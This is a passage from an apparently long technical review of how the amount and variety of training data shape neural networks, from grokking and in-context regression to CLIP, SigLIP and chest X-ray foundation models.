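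The physicist Shreyas Gokhale offers a different explanation. Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, describes training as a walk among possible methods, with paths between some of them. More data opens more paths. Below a critical amount, no route leads from memorising to the rule, however long training lasts. Physicists call this kind of change percolation, and it also describes how water finds a way through porous rock once enough of the pores connect. Just above the critical amount D_c, there are few routes and the walk is slow:

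time to learn the rule ∝ 1 / (D − D_c)

If D_c is 2,000 examples, cutting the data from 3,000 to 2,500 doubles the time, and cutting it to 2,100 multiplies the time by ten. Gokhale reports that this formula agrees with earlier measurements, but this is weak evidence for the paths themselves, because Gokhale chose the rules of the walk to fit earlier observations rather than deriving them from a real network. Ungrokking also fits Varma and colleagues' account better. If a lack of data merely closed the route between the two methods, a network that had already learned the rule should keep it.

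### Film and restaurant reviews

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) showed that the long delay depends on training settings, above all on the size of a network's internal numbers. By changing these settings, they produced grokking in networks trained on images, text and molecules, and removed it from networks trained on arithmetic. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) has the same aim but changes the network's design, removing some of the freedom the network needs to memorise.

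Zhu and colleagues used such settings to look for a critical data size in ordinary text. They multiplied a network's starting weights by ten, weakened the weight decay and trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The network memorised its training reviews, but its accuracy on new reviews stayed at 50%, the level expected from guessing, for about 350,000 steps and then jumped to about 87%.

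The jump appeared as training went on, while adding more reviews had a much smoother effect. Accuracy on film reviews rose gradually from about 67% to 80% or more as the training set grew. On Yelp reviews, performance fell by only about 5% when the researchers cut the training set from 352,000 reviews to a tenth of that.

Zhu and colleagues still give a critical size for these reviews, but they define it as the smallest number of examples with which a network reaches a chosen accuracy. Any rising learning curve has such a point. In the arithmetic experiment, it falls at a real break between 1,500 and 2,000 examples, but for the reviews it is critical only in the sense of *crossing a useful level*.

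Zhu and colleagues suggest that the results for reviews differ because language is messier than arithmetic and a larger collection lets a network pick up many partial regularities. A single word such as "dreadful" helps to classify a review, so the network can improve a little with each regularity it learns, whereas knowing part of the rule for addition is far less useful.

### Old problems and new ones

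A language model that does a task after seeing examples in its prompt might be recognising the task from its training text or working out a new one. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this question in a setting where they could calculate exactly the answers each method would give.

Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x (also eight numbers) and an output y. The output is the sum of the numbers in x, weighted by w, plus random noise. The network has to predict the output for the next input. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks for training and then tested the network on tasks outside the set.

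If only the M training tasks existed, the best method would be to compare each one with the prompt and average them according to how well they fit:

w = (s₁w₁ + … + s_M w_M) / (s₁ + … + s_M), where sᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error that task i makes on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. If any task could come up, the best method is a standard statistical formula called ridge regression, which ignores the list of training tasks. When w is a single number, it is:

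w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + σ²)

Suppose a network trained on only two tasks, lines with slopes of 1 and 3. The prompt gives two points from a new line with a slope of 1.5: an input of 1 with an output of 1.5, and an input of 2 with an output of 3. The total squared error is 1.25 for the first training task and 11.25 for the second. The recall method therefore gives the first task about 500 million times as much weight and estimates a slope of 1. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 7.5 / 5.25, or 1.43. For an input of 4, recall gives 4.0 and ridge regression gives 5.7, while the correct output is 6.

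Recall is better when the prompt comes from a training task. If the points lie on the line with a slope of 1, recall gives a slope of almost exactly 1, while ridge regression gives 0.95. A network that only minimised its training error would therefore learn recall.

Raventós and colleagues trained networks on 128 million prompts in total while varying the number of tasks the prompts came from. With up to 64 tasks, the networks' error matched that of the recall formula, and they did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, their error moved gradually towards that of ridge regression. The total amount of data stayed the same, so the change was caused by the diversity of the data rather than its volume.

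Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts without adding tasks. The extra data moved the network further from ridge regression when there were between about 1,000 and 16,000 tasks, but closer to it when there were about 33,000 or more. The effect of more data therefore reverses somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. They infer that the gradual change in method would become a sudden switch if the number of prompts per task were unlimited. This is an extrapolation, but they found the same threshold whether they used larger batches or more training steps.

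They also tested whether the networks with many tasks would have memorised them if trained for longer. A smaller network, with a lower threshold of around 3,000 tasks, kept that threshold when they trained it for four times as long. Below the threshold, its predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away, while above it they kept getting closer.

A network needs few training tasks to generalise, compared with the number of possible tasks. When the researchers doubled the length of the hidden list from 8 to 16 numbers, and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time. A network that relied on recall would need a training task close to every possible task, so the number of training tasks it needed would grow exponentially with the length of the list.

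These results are strong evidence that the network's method changed. Raventós and colleagues compared its outputs with two known formulas on problems where the formulas disagree, though they did not trace the calculation inside the network.

### Two networks that draw the same face

A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. It can do well on its training pictures by pulling every noisy input towards the training picture it most resembles, or by learning what such pictures have in common.

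To tell memorising from generalising, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of faces, with near-duplicates removed (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, 2023). They then gave both networks in each pair the same starting noise.

| Images for each network | What the two networks produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
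| 1,000 | Images similar to a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face, unlike those in either training set |

The two networks had no training image in common, so neither could have produced the shared face by copying. Every network had 7.6 million parameters, whatever the size of its training set, so the experiment is a good test of data volume. It also uses photographs instead of an artificial task. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call the change a phase transition, but the training sets in the table are too far apart in size to show a sharp jump. The distorted images at 1,000 training images look more like a gradual change.

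The results also held for photographs of bedrooms and for a second network design with a tenth as many parameters. The number of images needed depended on their subject and size, and on the network design. The two networks sometimes turned the same noise into different faces, so their agreement was imperfect.

A hundred thousand images is very few for learning how thousands of pixels vary together. Kadkhodaie and colleagues think it is enough because the networks already favour patterns that suit images, following their outlines and smooth areas. To test this, they scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way. The scrambled pictures contain the same information, but a network trained on 100,000 of them did much worse at removing noise. The amount of data a network needs to switch from memorising to generalising therefore depends on how well its design suits the data.

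Each network went through its images 1,000 times, so a larger collection also meant more training steps. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of collection size and training length by training networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey images of faces and checking their output throughout training. The networks began to make good images after about 100,000 steps, however many faces they had. Copying began later, after about 300 steps for each face in the collection.

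With 1,000 training faces, copying would start at around 300,000 steps, and with 32,768 faces at nearly 10 million. With fewer than about 330, it would start before the images were any good. The number of faces needed to avoid copying therefore depends on when training stops. It is about 3,300 for a million steps and 33,000 for ten million. Copying never begins above a much larger number of faces, which depends on the network, because the network cannot store that many images.

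Longer training encourages copying, so the additional steps can't explain why Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks stopped copying when they had more images. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later with more images even when every step used the whole collection. In that setup, after the same number of steps, every network had seen each of its images equally often. This rules out the simpler explanation that a network copies an image once it has seen it often enough.

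*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) connects these experiments with the arithmetic tables by describing a diffusion model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. The model first memorised and later generalised. When each number had only one picture, it used the same combinations of sines and cosines as Nanda and colleagues' networks.

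### Many small jumps and a smooth total

A language model's overall error falls smoothly as data grows, even if networks learn rules suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. On their account, a model's knowledge consists of separate skills and facts, each either learned or not learned. Some are useful far more often than others, and a model learns one once its training data contains enough examples of it. The pattern was similar for Gu and colleagues' biographies, which a model learned only when they were frequent enough.

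Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the skills follows a power law. If k is a skill's rank, with 1 for the most common, the share of examples that depend on it is:

p(k) = c / k^(α+1)

The constant c makes the shares add up to one. If α = 1, c is about 0.61, so the most common skill occurs in 61% of the examples, the second in 15% and the tenth in 0.6%. If a model needs 100 examples to learn each skill, it learns seven skills from 10,000 examples, because the seventh skill appears about 124 times and the eighth only about 95 times.

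| Training examples | Skills learned | Examples that need a skill the model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 8.1% |
| 100,000 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 77 | 0.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 246 | 0.25% |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the last column to a little under a third of its previous value. This is a scaling law with an exponent of one half, and in general the exponent is α / (α + 1). But a researcher who tests only the twentieth skill sees the model fail with 60,000 training examples and succeed with 70,000, because that skill needs about 66,000. Over the same increase, the share of all examples that the model can't handle falls only from 3.1% to 3.0%.

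Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network receives a string of 100 zeros and ones and has to determine whether three particular positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. A label identifies which puzzle to solve, and some labels are much more common than others. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the network learned the puzzles one after another, roughly in order of frequency. It learned each quite suddenly, but its total error followed a power law.

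The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tested how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual words. A few predictions improved in a single step as the models grew, but most improved at several model sizes. They suggest that such a prediction depends on several skills, and concede that learning may be gradual. They also grouped predictions that seemed to use the same part of a model and measured how steeply the group sizes fell off. They found an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory predicts 1.08. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit many others. The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of more data.

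The theory also links two exponents that researchers have measured separately. If error falls with model size with an exponent of α, it should fall with data with an exponent of α / (α + 1). The original Chinchilla fit has a model-size exponent of 0.339, which gives a data exponent of 0.253, fairly close to the published 0.285. But Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected data exponent of 0.366 would require a model-size exponent of about 0.58, far above the original 0.339.

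Michaud and colleagues assume the power law of skills. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive it, again using percolation. Brill's connections join pieces of data that require the same behaviour, whereas Gokhale's paths connect methods. When connections are scarce, the data forms many separate clusters, each acting as a skill. At the critical density of connections, the sizes of these clusters follow a power law with α = 1, the value in the example above. When connections are plentiful, one cluster dominates, and a network learns a single function more and more precisely, without jumps.

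Whether new skills appear suddenly would then depend on the structure of the data, which could explain why arithmetic and film reviews give such different curves. But if each skill is easy to learn once examples of it appear, Brill's α of 1 implies a data exponent of one half. Measured exponents for language models are lower, ranging from roughly 0.1 (cited by Gokhale) to 0.38 (Barkeshli and colleagues). Brill tested the theory only on artificial data.

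### From small networks to large models

The switch from memorising to generalising is easy to see in these artificial tasks because each has one exact rule, and a partial version of it is not much use. The network also trains on the same few thousand equations repeatedly, so it has time to memorise them first. Large language models train on far more text and repeat much less of it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that these models also switch from memorising to rules, but so early in training that nobody notices. Their arithmetic results make this plausible, since the delay before generalising disappeared when there was plenty of data, but they did not look for the switch inside a large model.

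The image experiments are closer to practical systems, and they show that a large collection doesn't entirely prevent memorisation. A network can generalise about most faces and still have memorised a few. Bonnaire and colleagues cite research in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two widely used image generators, reproduced some of their training images.

Critical data sizes from small networks also can't be applied directly to larger ones, because they change with the network's size. When Raventós and colleagues made their smaller network wider or deeper, it needed more tasks before it stopped relying on recall. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that larger networks needed more film reviews to reach the same accuracy, although they think their artificial settings may be responsible. A network with more capacity can memorise more, so a developer who enlarges a model and its training data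 together may also be raising the critical data size.

For learning from a prompt, the number of training tasks is also hard to measure. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks because they had made them, but in a collection of web text it is unclear what counts as one task. Their results suggest that whether more data helps depends on the number of tasks. When that number was below the threshold, adding examples of familiar tasks made their networks worse at new ones.

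## Image-text models up to 100 billion examples

Researchers can count the contents of a collection of captioned pictures more easily than the tasks in web text, because they can search for each kind of object. The web also has so many captioned pictures that researchers have tested the effect of data volume using up to 100 billion examples.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Earlier image networks, including those that Gupta's team at Google trained on 300 million pictures, learned a fixed list of categories, so adding a category meant collecting new labelled examples. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues replaced the list with ordinary text. Their model, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from 400 million pictures and the words that accompanied them online.

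CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. At each training step, the networks receive 32,768 pictures with their captions. The training procedure adjusts both networks so that each picture's numbers become more like those of its own caption and less like those of the other captions. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A formula turns the similarities into probabilities:

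P(caption j belongs to picture i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / (sum of exp(s_ik / τ) over all captions k)

The parameter τ starts at 0.07 and changes during training. At 0.07, if a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to one caption and 0.2 to the only other caption, the first caption gets a probability of 81%.

The same calculation can sort pictures into categories that nobody specified during training. The user writes "a photo of a goldfish", "a photo of a tench" and so on, and picks the text most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. Researchers have since built medical models the same way, using X-rays and doctors' reports.

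### Volume, captions or variety

This ability predates CLIP. Radford and colleagues cite a 2017 system that scored 11.5% on ImageNet without labelled examples, when guessing among the 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. A later CLIP-style model, trained on only 15 million pairs, scored 37.9%. These scores suggest that the ability existed in a weak form before it became useful, but they don't form a learning curve, because the systems differ in design as well as data.

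The training task also mattered. OpenAI first tried to predict the exact words of each caption. Predicting the words without their order was three times as efficient, and matching whole captions to pictures improved efficiency by another factor of four. Radford and colleagues then trained eight CLIP models with widely different amounts of computation, and performance on new tasks rose smoothly with computation. All eight made 32 passes through the same 400 million pairs, so this comparison doesn't show how the amount of data affects performance.

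Captions are necessary for zero-shot classification because they connect pictures to words. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 2 billion web pictures without captions. These networks can't classify pictures by category name without further training, but they learned to represent pictures about as well as CLIP. The researchers attached each network to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. With 5 billion parameters or more, the picture-only networks did slightly better on average than CLIP models of the same size trained on the same pictures with captions.

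Variety seems to explain another of CLIP's strengths, its robustness to changes in the pictures. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test with new pictures, most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points, while CLIP lost 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. Since more accurate networks usually do better on the new pictures too, they used a measure that allows for this:

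effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy expected from ImageNet-trained networks with the same ImageNet score

For example, an ImageNet-trained network that scores 75% on the original test should score about 63% on the new one. A CLIP model that scores 75% on the original test and 69% on the new one has an effective robustness of 6 points, the difference between 69% and 63%.

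To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some networks on this text and others on the category labels for the same pictures. The two groups were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

They then trained a network on a more varied set of 15 million Flickr pictures, without the captions. To adapt it to ImageNet's categories, they used 1.7 million of the pictures, labelled by searching the captions for category names. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, just below the 37.9% of the CLIP-style model trained on the same collection, and was about as robust. Changing the wording of the prompts made no real difference to robustness, and CLIP's kind of training task wasn't the source of it either.

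To assess the effect of data volume, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies, in which randomly removing training examples lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. They concluded that the robustness came from the variety of the pictures. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied pictures without labelling them. But the experiments compared only a few collections and did not isolate the effect of variety. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause as an open question.

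Accuracy depends on both data volume and caption quality. When Fang and colleagues replaced the Flickr text with "A photo of a" and the category name, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 50.5% without any new pictures.

### The cost of a rare concept

If training on a large enough collection gave a model a general ability to recognise whatever a user names, the model should recognise rare things almost as well as common ones. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* on ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate pictures from text. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests occurred in five training collections, the largest with 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted only if the caption named the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture.

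Average accuracy rose in a straight line against the logarithm of this count:

accuracy = a + g × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of pairs containing the concept, g is the gain from ten times as many, and a is a constant. To see how much data this requires, suppose g is 10 percentage points, a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after 100 examples, and the concept occurs once in every million pairs.

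| Accuracy | Examples of the concept | Web pairs needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 100 million |
| 40% | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 50% | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| 60% | 100,000 | 100 billion |

The first 10 points take 900 more examples, while the last 10 take 90,000 more. A developer who wants the model to recognise a particular snake would do better to look for pictures of that snake than to enlarge the whole collection.

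Accuracy on a concept still depends on how often that concept appears, even in the largest collection, which counts against a general leap in ability. "Zero-shot" is a misleading name for what these models do, since their training data usually includes many examples of the things they recognise. The averages are smooth, but accuracy on individual concepts could still jump, as separate skills do in Michaud and colleagues' account.

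Udandarao and colleagues compared different concepts within a collection rather than adding examples of a single concept, so the figures in the table assume that adding examples would have the same effect. Common things may also be easier to recognise for other reasons, such as the training data containing more near-copies of their test pictures. To check this, the researchers examined a model trained on a collection of 200 million pairs after the 50 million most similar to the tests were removed. Accuracy was lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of the number of examples of a concept.

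More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare. The same ones tended to be rare in every collection, so combining collections would not solve the problem. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, however, each additional point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 more points on the rare concepts. A better model may therefore need fewer examples of each rare concept.

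### From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs

The largest experiment comes from Google. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from them. They used SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, in three sizes. The length of training was fixed at 100 billion pairs, so models trained on the smallest collection processed each pair 100 times, while those trained on the largest processed each pair once. The table gives the scores of the largest model.

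| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet categories | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Finding a picture's English caption (COCO) | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Naming landmarks around the world | 52.0% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Guessing where a household photograph comes from | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Finding a picture's Telugu caption | 3.6% | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Finding a picture's Maori caption | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

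Going from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs raised the average score on 15 common tests by less than 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points on six tests of cultural diversity. The largest cultural gain was on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from countries and income groups around the world. The model had to guess where each photograph came from after seeing ten examples from each place. The average score for matching pictures and captions rose by 2.8 points for seven less-used languages, compared with 1.3 points for more widely used ones.

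Longer training and a larger model both helped much more on ImageNet. With the 10-billion-pair collection, making ten passes through the data instead of one raised the largest model's score from 70.4% to 74.4%. Going from the smallest model to the largest added about 14 points.

The Telugu results show that the effects of data volume and training length depend on each other. Telugu appears on about 0.036% of web pages, which suggests around 360,000 Telugu pairs in the smallest collection and 36 million in the largest. With the smallest, the score was about 4% after both 3 billion and 100 billion pairs of training. With the other two collections, the scores were close after 10 billion pairs, at 16.2% and 17.5%, because training had not yet repeated pairs from either one. The gap widened only with further training, when fresh pairs helped more than repeated ones.

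It is unclear whether the rise from 3.6% to 26.9% was a sharp jump, because there are no results between 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. The rise also depended on Telugu's share of the data. When Wang and colleagues repeated examples from the seven less-used languages to raise each one's share to 1%, the middle-sized model's Telugu score with the smallest collection rose from 3.9% to 19.0%, without any new Telugu pairs. This resembles Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies, where a model learned facts only when they made up enough of its training text.

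Across the seven languages, this change in the mixture helped more than using ten times as much data. With 10 billion pairs, it raised the middle-sized model's average score from 22.9% to 28.0%, while moving to 100 billion pairs without it raised the score only to 25.0%. The change lowered scores on the more widely used languages by less than one point. Results also began to improve for Maori, which accounts for about one page in 100,000. With the largest collection, the score for finding the picture that matches a Maori caption rose from 0.4% to 3.8%.

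Some ways of cleaning a collection have the opposite effect. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to discard pairs whose picture and text don't seem to match. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English pairs filtered this way with 5 billion unfiltered pairs. Filtering improved scores on common tests, raising ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points and caption finding by 3 points, but it lowered the score for guessing the origin of household photographs from 27.5% to 17.2%.

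### Learning to read the words in pictures

The best candidate for a sharp jump in these models is the ability to read text inside a picture. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) made 3,000 test pictures with a caption written in each, and checked whether CLIP models could find the matching caption. They tested 32 saved copies of the model from each training run.

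Accuracy on ImageNet rose from the start of training, but the models could hardly read until they had processed about 200 million image-text pairs. Their reading score then climbed steeply and eventually passed 70%. The rise came at about the same point in runs of 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion pairs. Among 114 public CLIP-type models, reading appeared once models reached around 40% accuracy on ImageNet, although the models differed in design and training data.

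The runs drew on a collection of 1.4 billion pairs, so more training also meant more new data. They therefore don't show whether repeating 20 million pairs ten times would have been enough. The scoring may also exaggerate the jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued for language models, because a model gets credit only if it ranks the right caption first.

The models' learning was also limited. Park and colleagues tested whether the models could match a picture of a written caption with an ordinary picture of the scene it described. This ability appeared later and reached only about 10% after more than a billion pairs. A larger model trained on the same number of pairs reached about 20%. The models may have been matching the shapes of words without connecting them to their meanings.

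In the picture-only networks, reading improved more steadily. Fan and colleagues' largest network, with 7 billion parameters, scored 15, 24, 30 and 36 out of 100 on one reading test after processing 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion pictures. The collection contained only 2 billion different pictures, so the last two gains came from longer training. With training fixed at 2 billion pictures, going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the score from 9 to 24. All these networks had processed far more than the 200 million examples at which Park and colleagues saw their jump, so the smooth rise doesn't contradict that jump.

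Fan and colleagues found that larger networks scored higher when trained on the web pictures, but not when trained on ImageNet alone. As the networks grew from 1 billion to 5 billion parameters, the average score for answering questions about pictures rose from 49 to 53 out of 100 with the web pictures and stayed at about 46 with ImageNet. The web collection was both larger and more varied, so either difference could explain the result.

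The choice of pictures mattered more than their number for reading text. Fan and colleagues kept only the 1.3% of web pictures that contained charts, tables or documents, about 26 million, and trained a 2-billion-parameter network on them repeatedly until it had processed 2 billion pictures, counting repeats. Its average score on reading and charts was 40.4, compared with 26.8 for the same network trained on the full collection and 36.1 for a CLIP model of the same size that was also trained on captions. Its score on general questions about pictures fell by about 2 points.

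## Chest X-rays, from 30,000 to 3.5 million images

Chest X-rays are among the most common medical images, but a collection usually contains only a few hundred thousand to a few million, far fewer images than the web collections used to train CLIP and SigLIP. Some reviewers still expect large collections to bring new abilities to medicine. Developers pretrain foundation models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. In *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that these models' enormous training data and parameter counts "lead to emergent capabilities" missing from smaller models. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, also suggests that scale can produce new behaviour.

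Neither review gives medical evidence for this. Niu and colleagues point to GPT-3's ability to learn a task from its prompt, but the GPT-3 models differed in size and were all trained on the same amount of text. The 2025 review cites one general source, and the abilities it lists, such as better understanding of data, could come from gradual progress. Both reviews also say that performance improves predictably with scale, which is no reason to expect a sudden change.

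### Two models and five collections

The most direct test is *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025). Ilse, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic continued pretraining two existing models, MedImageInsight and RAD-DINO, on 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million or 3.5 million of the clinic's chest X-rays. Each collection included all the smaller ones. MedImageInsight learns to match images with text, as CLIP does, but its text is mostly radiologists' reports. RAD-DINO learns from images alone, partly by predicting hidden patches.

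The researchers then froze each model and trained a small classifier on its output to detect 19 findings, such as rib fractures, and to recognise X-rays with no finding. They scored the results by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged X-rays that show the finding. Flagging more X-rays catches more fractures but usually raises more false alarms, so AUPRC averages precision over the whole range from catching a few fractures to catching them all. A perfect classifier scores 100, and guessing scores about the percentage of X-rays that have the finding, which is 2.3 for rib fractures.

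The average score rose smoothly with the number of added X-rays, D, and fitted a power law:

AUPRC = α × D^k

The exponent k was 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. The largest collection is 117 times the size of the smallest, so the expected gains are:

117^0.012 = 1.059 for MedImageInsight

117^0.004 = 1.019 for RAD-DINO

With 117 times more data, the two models' scores rose by about 6% and 2%, or roughly 3 points and 1 point, to 52.8 and 50.4. If the trend continued, MedImageInsight would need more than 6 billion X-rays to gain another 5 points. Ilse and colleagues also conclude that raising the average may require billions of images, and they recommend looking for the tasks that would benefit most instead of just collecting more.

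Two features of the experiment may have flattened the curve. First, both models had prior training. MedImageInsight had already learned from about 500,000 chest X-rays and 3.3 million other medical images, so the total number of chest X-rays in its training rose less than eightfold, from about 530,000 to 4 million. Second, the classifiers learned from the same 1.5 million or so labelled X-rays each time, which may have partly made up for less pretraining.

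Longer training may have made the curve steeper. At each collection size, both models trained for the same time, but that time rose from 20 minutes for the smallest collection to almost 41 hours for the largest. The experiment therefore compares the two methods fairly but can't separate the effect of more X-rays from that of more training.

### Rib fractures and misplaced tubes

The average gain is small, but some individual gains are larger. The table compares the original MedImageInsight with the version trained on 3.5 million more X-rays and their reports.

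| Finding | Share of X-rays | Original model | After 3.5 million X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 10.4% | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Collapsed lung | 2.6% | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Rib fracture | 2.3% | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Enlarged pulmonary artery | 0.6% | 28.3 | 32.1 |
| Thickened airway walls | 0.6% | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | | 50.3 | 52.8 |

Some of these gains probably came from adapting to the clinic's scanners, patients and style of reporting, rather than from the volume of data. For rib fractures, 30,000 of the clinic's X-rays were already enough for the model to beat its original version. Label errors may also limit how far better pretraining can raise some of the lowest scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the labels from the reports, and Ilse and colleagues suspect that many are wrong, because radiologists disagree, reports contain mistakes and GPT-4o sometimes misreads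 them.

More data made one of the models worse on an outside collection. Ilse and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on VinDr, a public set of about 9,000 X-rays. The original RAD-DINO scored 60.2, and the version trained on 3.5 million more X-rays scored 57.7. MedImageInsight improved from 52.0 to 58.9. The researchers think that RAD-DINO's original training images resembled VinDr more closely, and that the model lost some of what it had learned from them. VinDr's test set has only about 900 images, so the curves are noisy. Still, a hospital that adds millions of its own X-rays can't assume the model will improve on X-rays from elsewhere.

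The change that looks most like a new ability is in detecting misplaced tubes and lines that doctors have inserted into patients. Ilse and colleagues connected each image model to a language model that writes radiology reports, then checked whether the reports identified the misplaced tubes. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the misplaced tubes and raises few false alarms. RAD-DINO's score rose from 30.2 to 41.3, and MedImageInsight's from 29.8 to 33.2. RAD-DINO needed only 100,000 of the clinic's X-rays to outscore its original version, and adding more data soon produced little further improvement. Because there was only one report-writing system for each dataset size, and the scores were uncertain by about 5 points either way, we can't tell whether the early rise was a sharp jump.

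To see how the models represented a chest tube, the researchers chose the tip of one tube in an X-ray and mapped which other parts of the picture each model treated as similar. After 30,000 images, both models missed parts of the chest tubes. After 3.5 million, their final layers came closer to picking out only the chest tubes. This is better evidence for a change of method than a higher score would be, but it comes from a single X-ray and two collection sizes.

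MedImageInsight probably did worse at finding misplaced tubes because reports often leave out where a tube ends. Ilse and colleagues had GPT-4o list the tubes named in each report, then trained another version of MedImageInsight with these labels added. This version scored 37.2 on misplaced tubes, compared with 33.2 for the original, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It also traced the outlines of tubes more accurately on a public collection. The labels contained only tube names, taken from reports the model was already using. Gu and colleagues' short biographies worked in a similar way, by stating facts from the training text more briefly.

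The overall accuracy of the reports changed much less. On RadFact, a measure of whether their statements are correct, MedImageInsight rose from 63.8 to 64.7 and RAD-DINO didn't improve. But only the image models' pretraining data grew, while the number of examples for learning to write reports stayed the same. UCSF's *What Large-Scale Training Data Reveals About the Future of Radiology AI* describes a more favourable result from the company Bunkerhill, whose system learned from 1.27 million pairs and scored 78.6, above an earlier report-writing system. The two scores come from different tests, so we can't use them to judge which use of the data works better.

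### A steeper curve for collapsed lungs

Researchers in Singapore found a much larger effect in 2022, in an experiment with one task and no separate pretraining on X-rays and reports. They trained three kinds of network to detect collapsed lungs, using from 2,000 to 291,454 labelled X-rays from two public collections. They tested every version on 525 emergency department X-rays from outside both collections.

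Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a collapsed lung than to a random one without. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and 1 minus AUROC is the share of such pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order.

| Network | AUROC with 20,000 X-rays | AUROC with 291,454 | Reduction in wrongly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 64% |
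| DenseNet-121 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 53% |
| EfficientNet | 0.92 | 0.98 | 75% |

AUROC rose quickly up to about 20,000 images and more slowly after that, so the researchers warned developers about diminishing returns. But adding the remaining 271,000 images removed between half and three quarters of the ranking mistakes, which could matter a great deal to an emergency department.

A Stanford team had earlier trained networks on 20,000 labelled X-rays and found that they could accurately separate normal from abnormal ones, according to Health Imaging's *Stanford researchers find more data isn’t better when training AI*. Whether 20,000 is enough depends on the task and on how many mistakes a hospital will accept, so it isn't a natural threshold. The same applies to any claim about *crossing a useful level*.

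The choice of network mattered about as much as the number of images. EfficientNet with 20,000 X-rays nearly matched DenseNet-121 with 291,454. Design can also save computation. In *Empirical Analysis of Scaling Vision Foundation Models for Chest X-rays*, Al Mahrooqi, Munjal and Rajan report that their own image model used 46% less computation in pretraining than RAD-DINO and had an average AUROC of 87.9%, compared with RAD-DINO's 87.3%.

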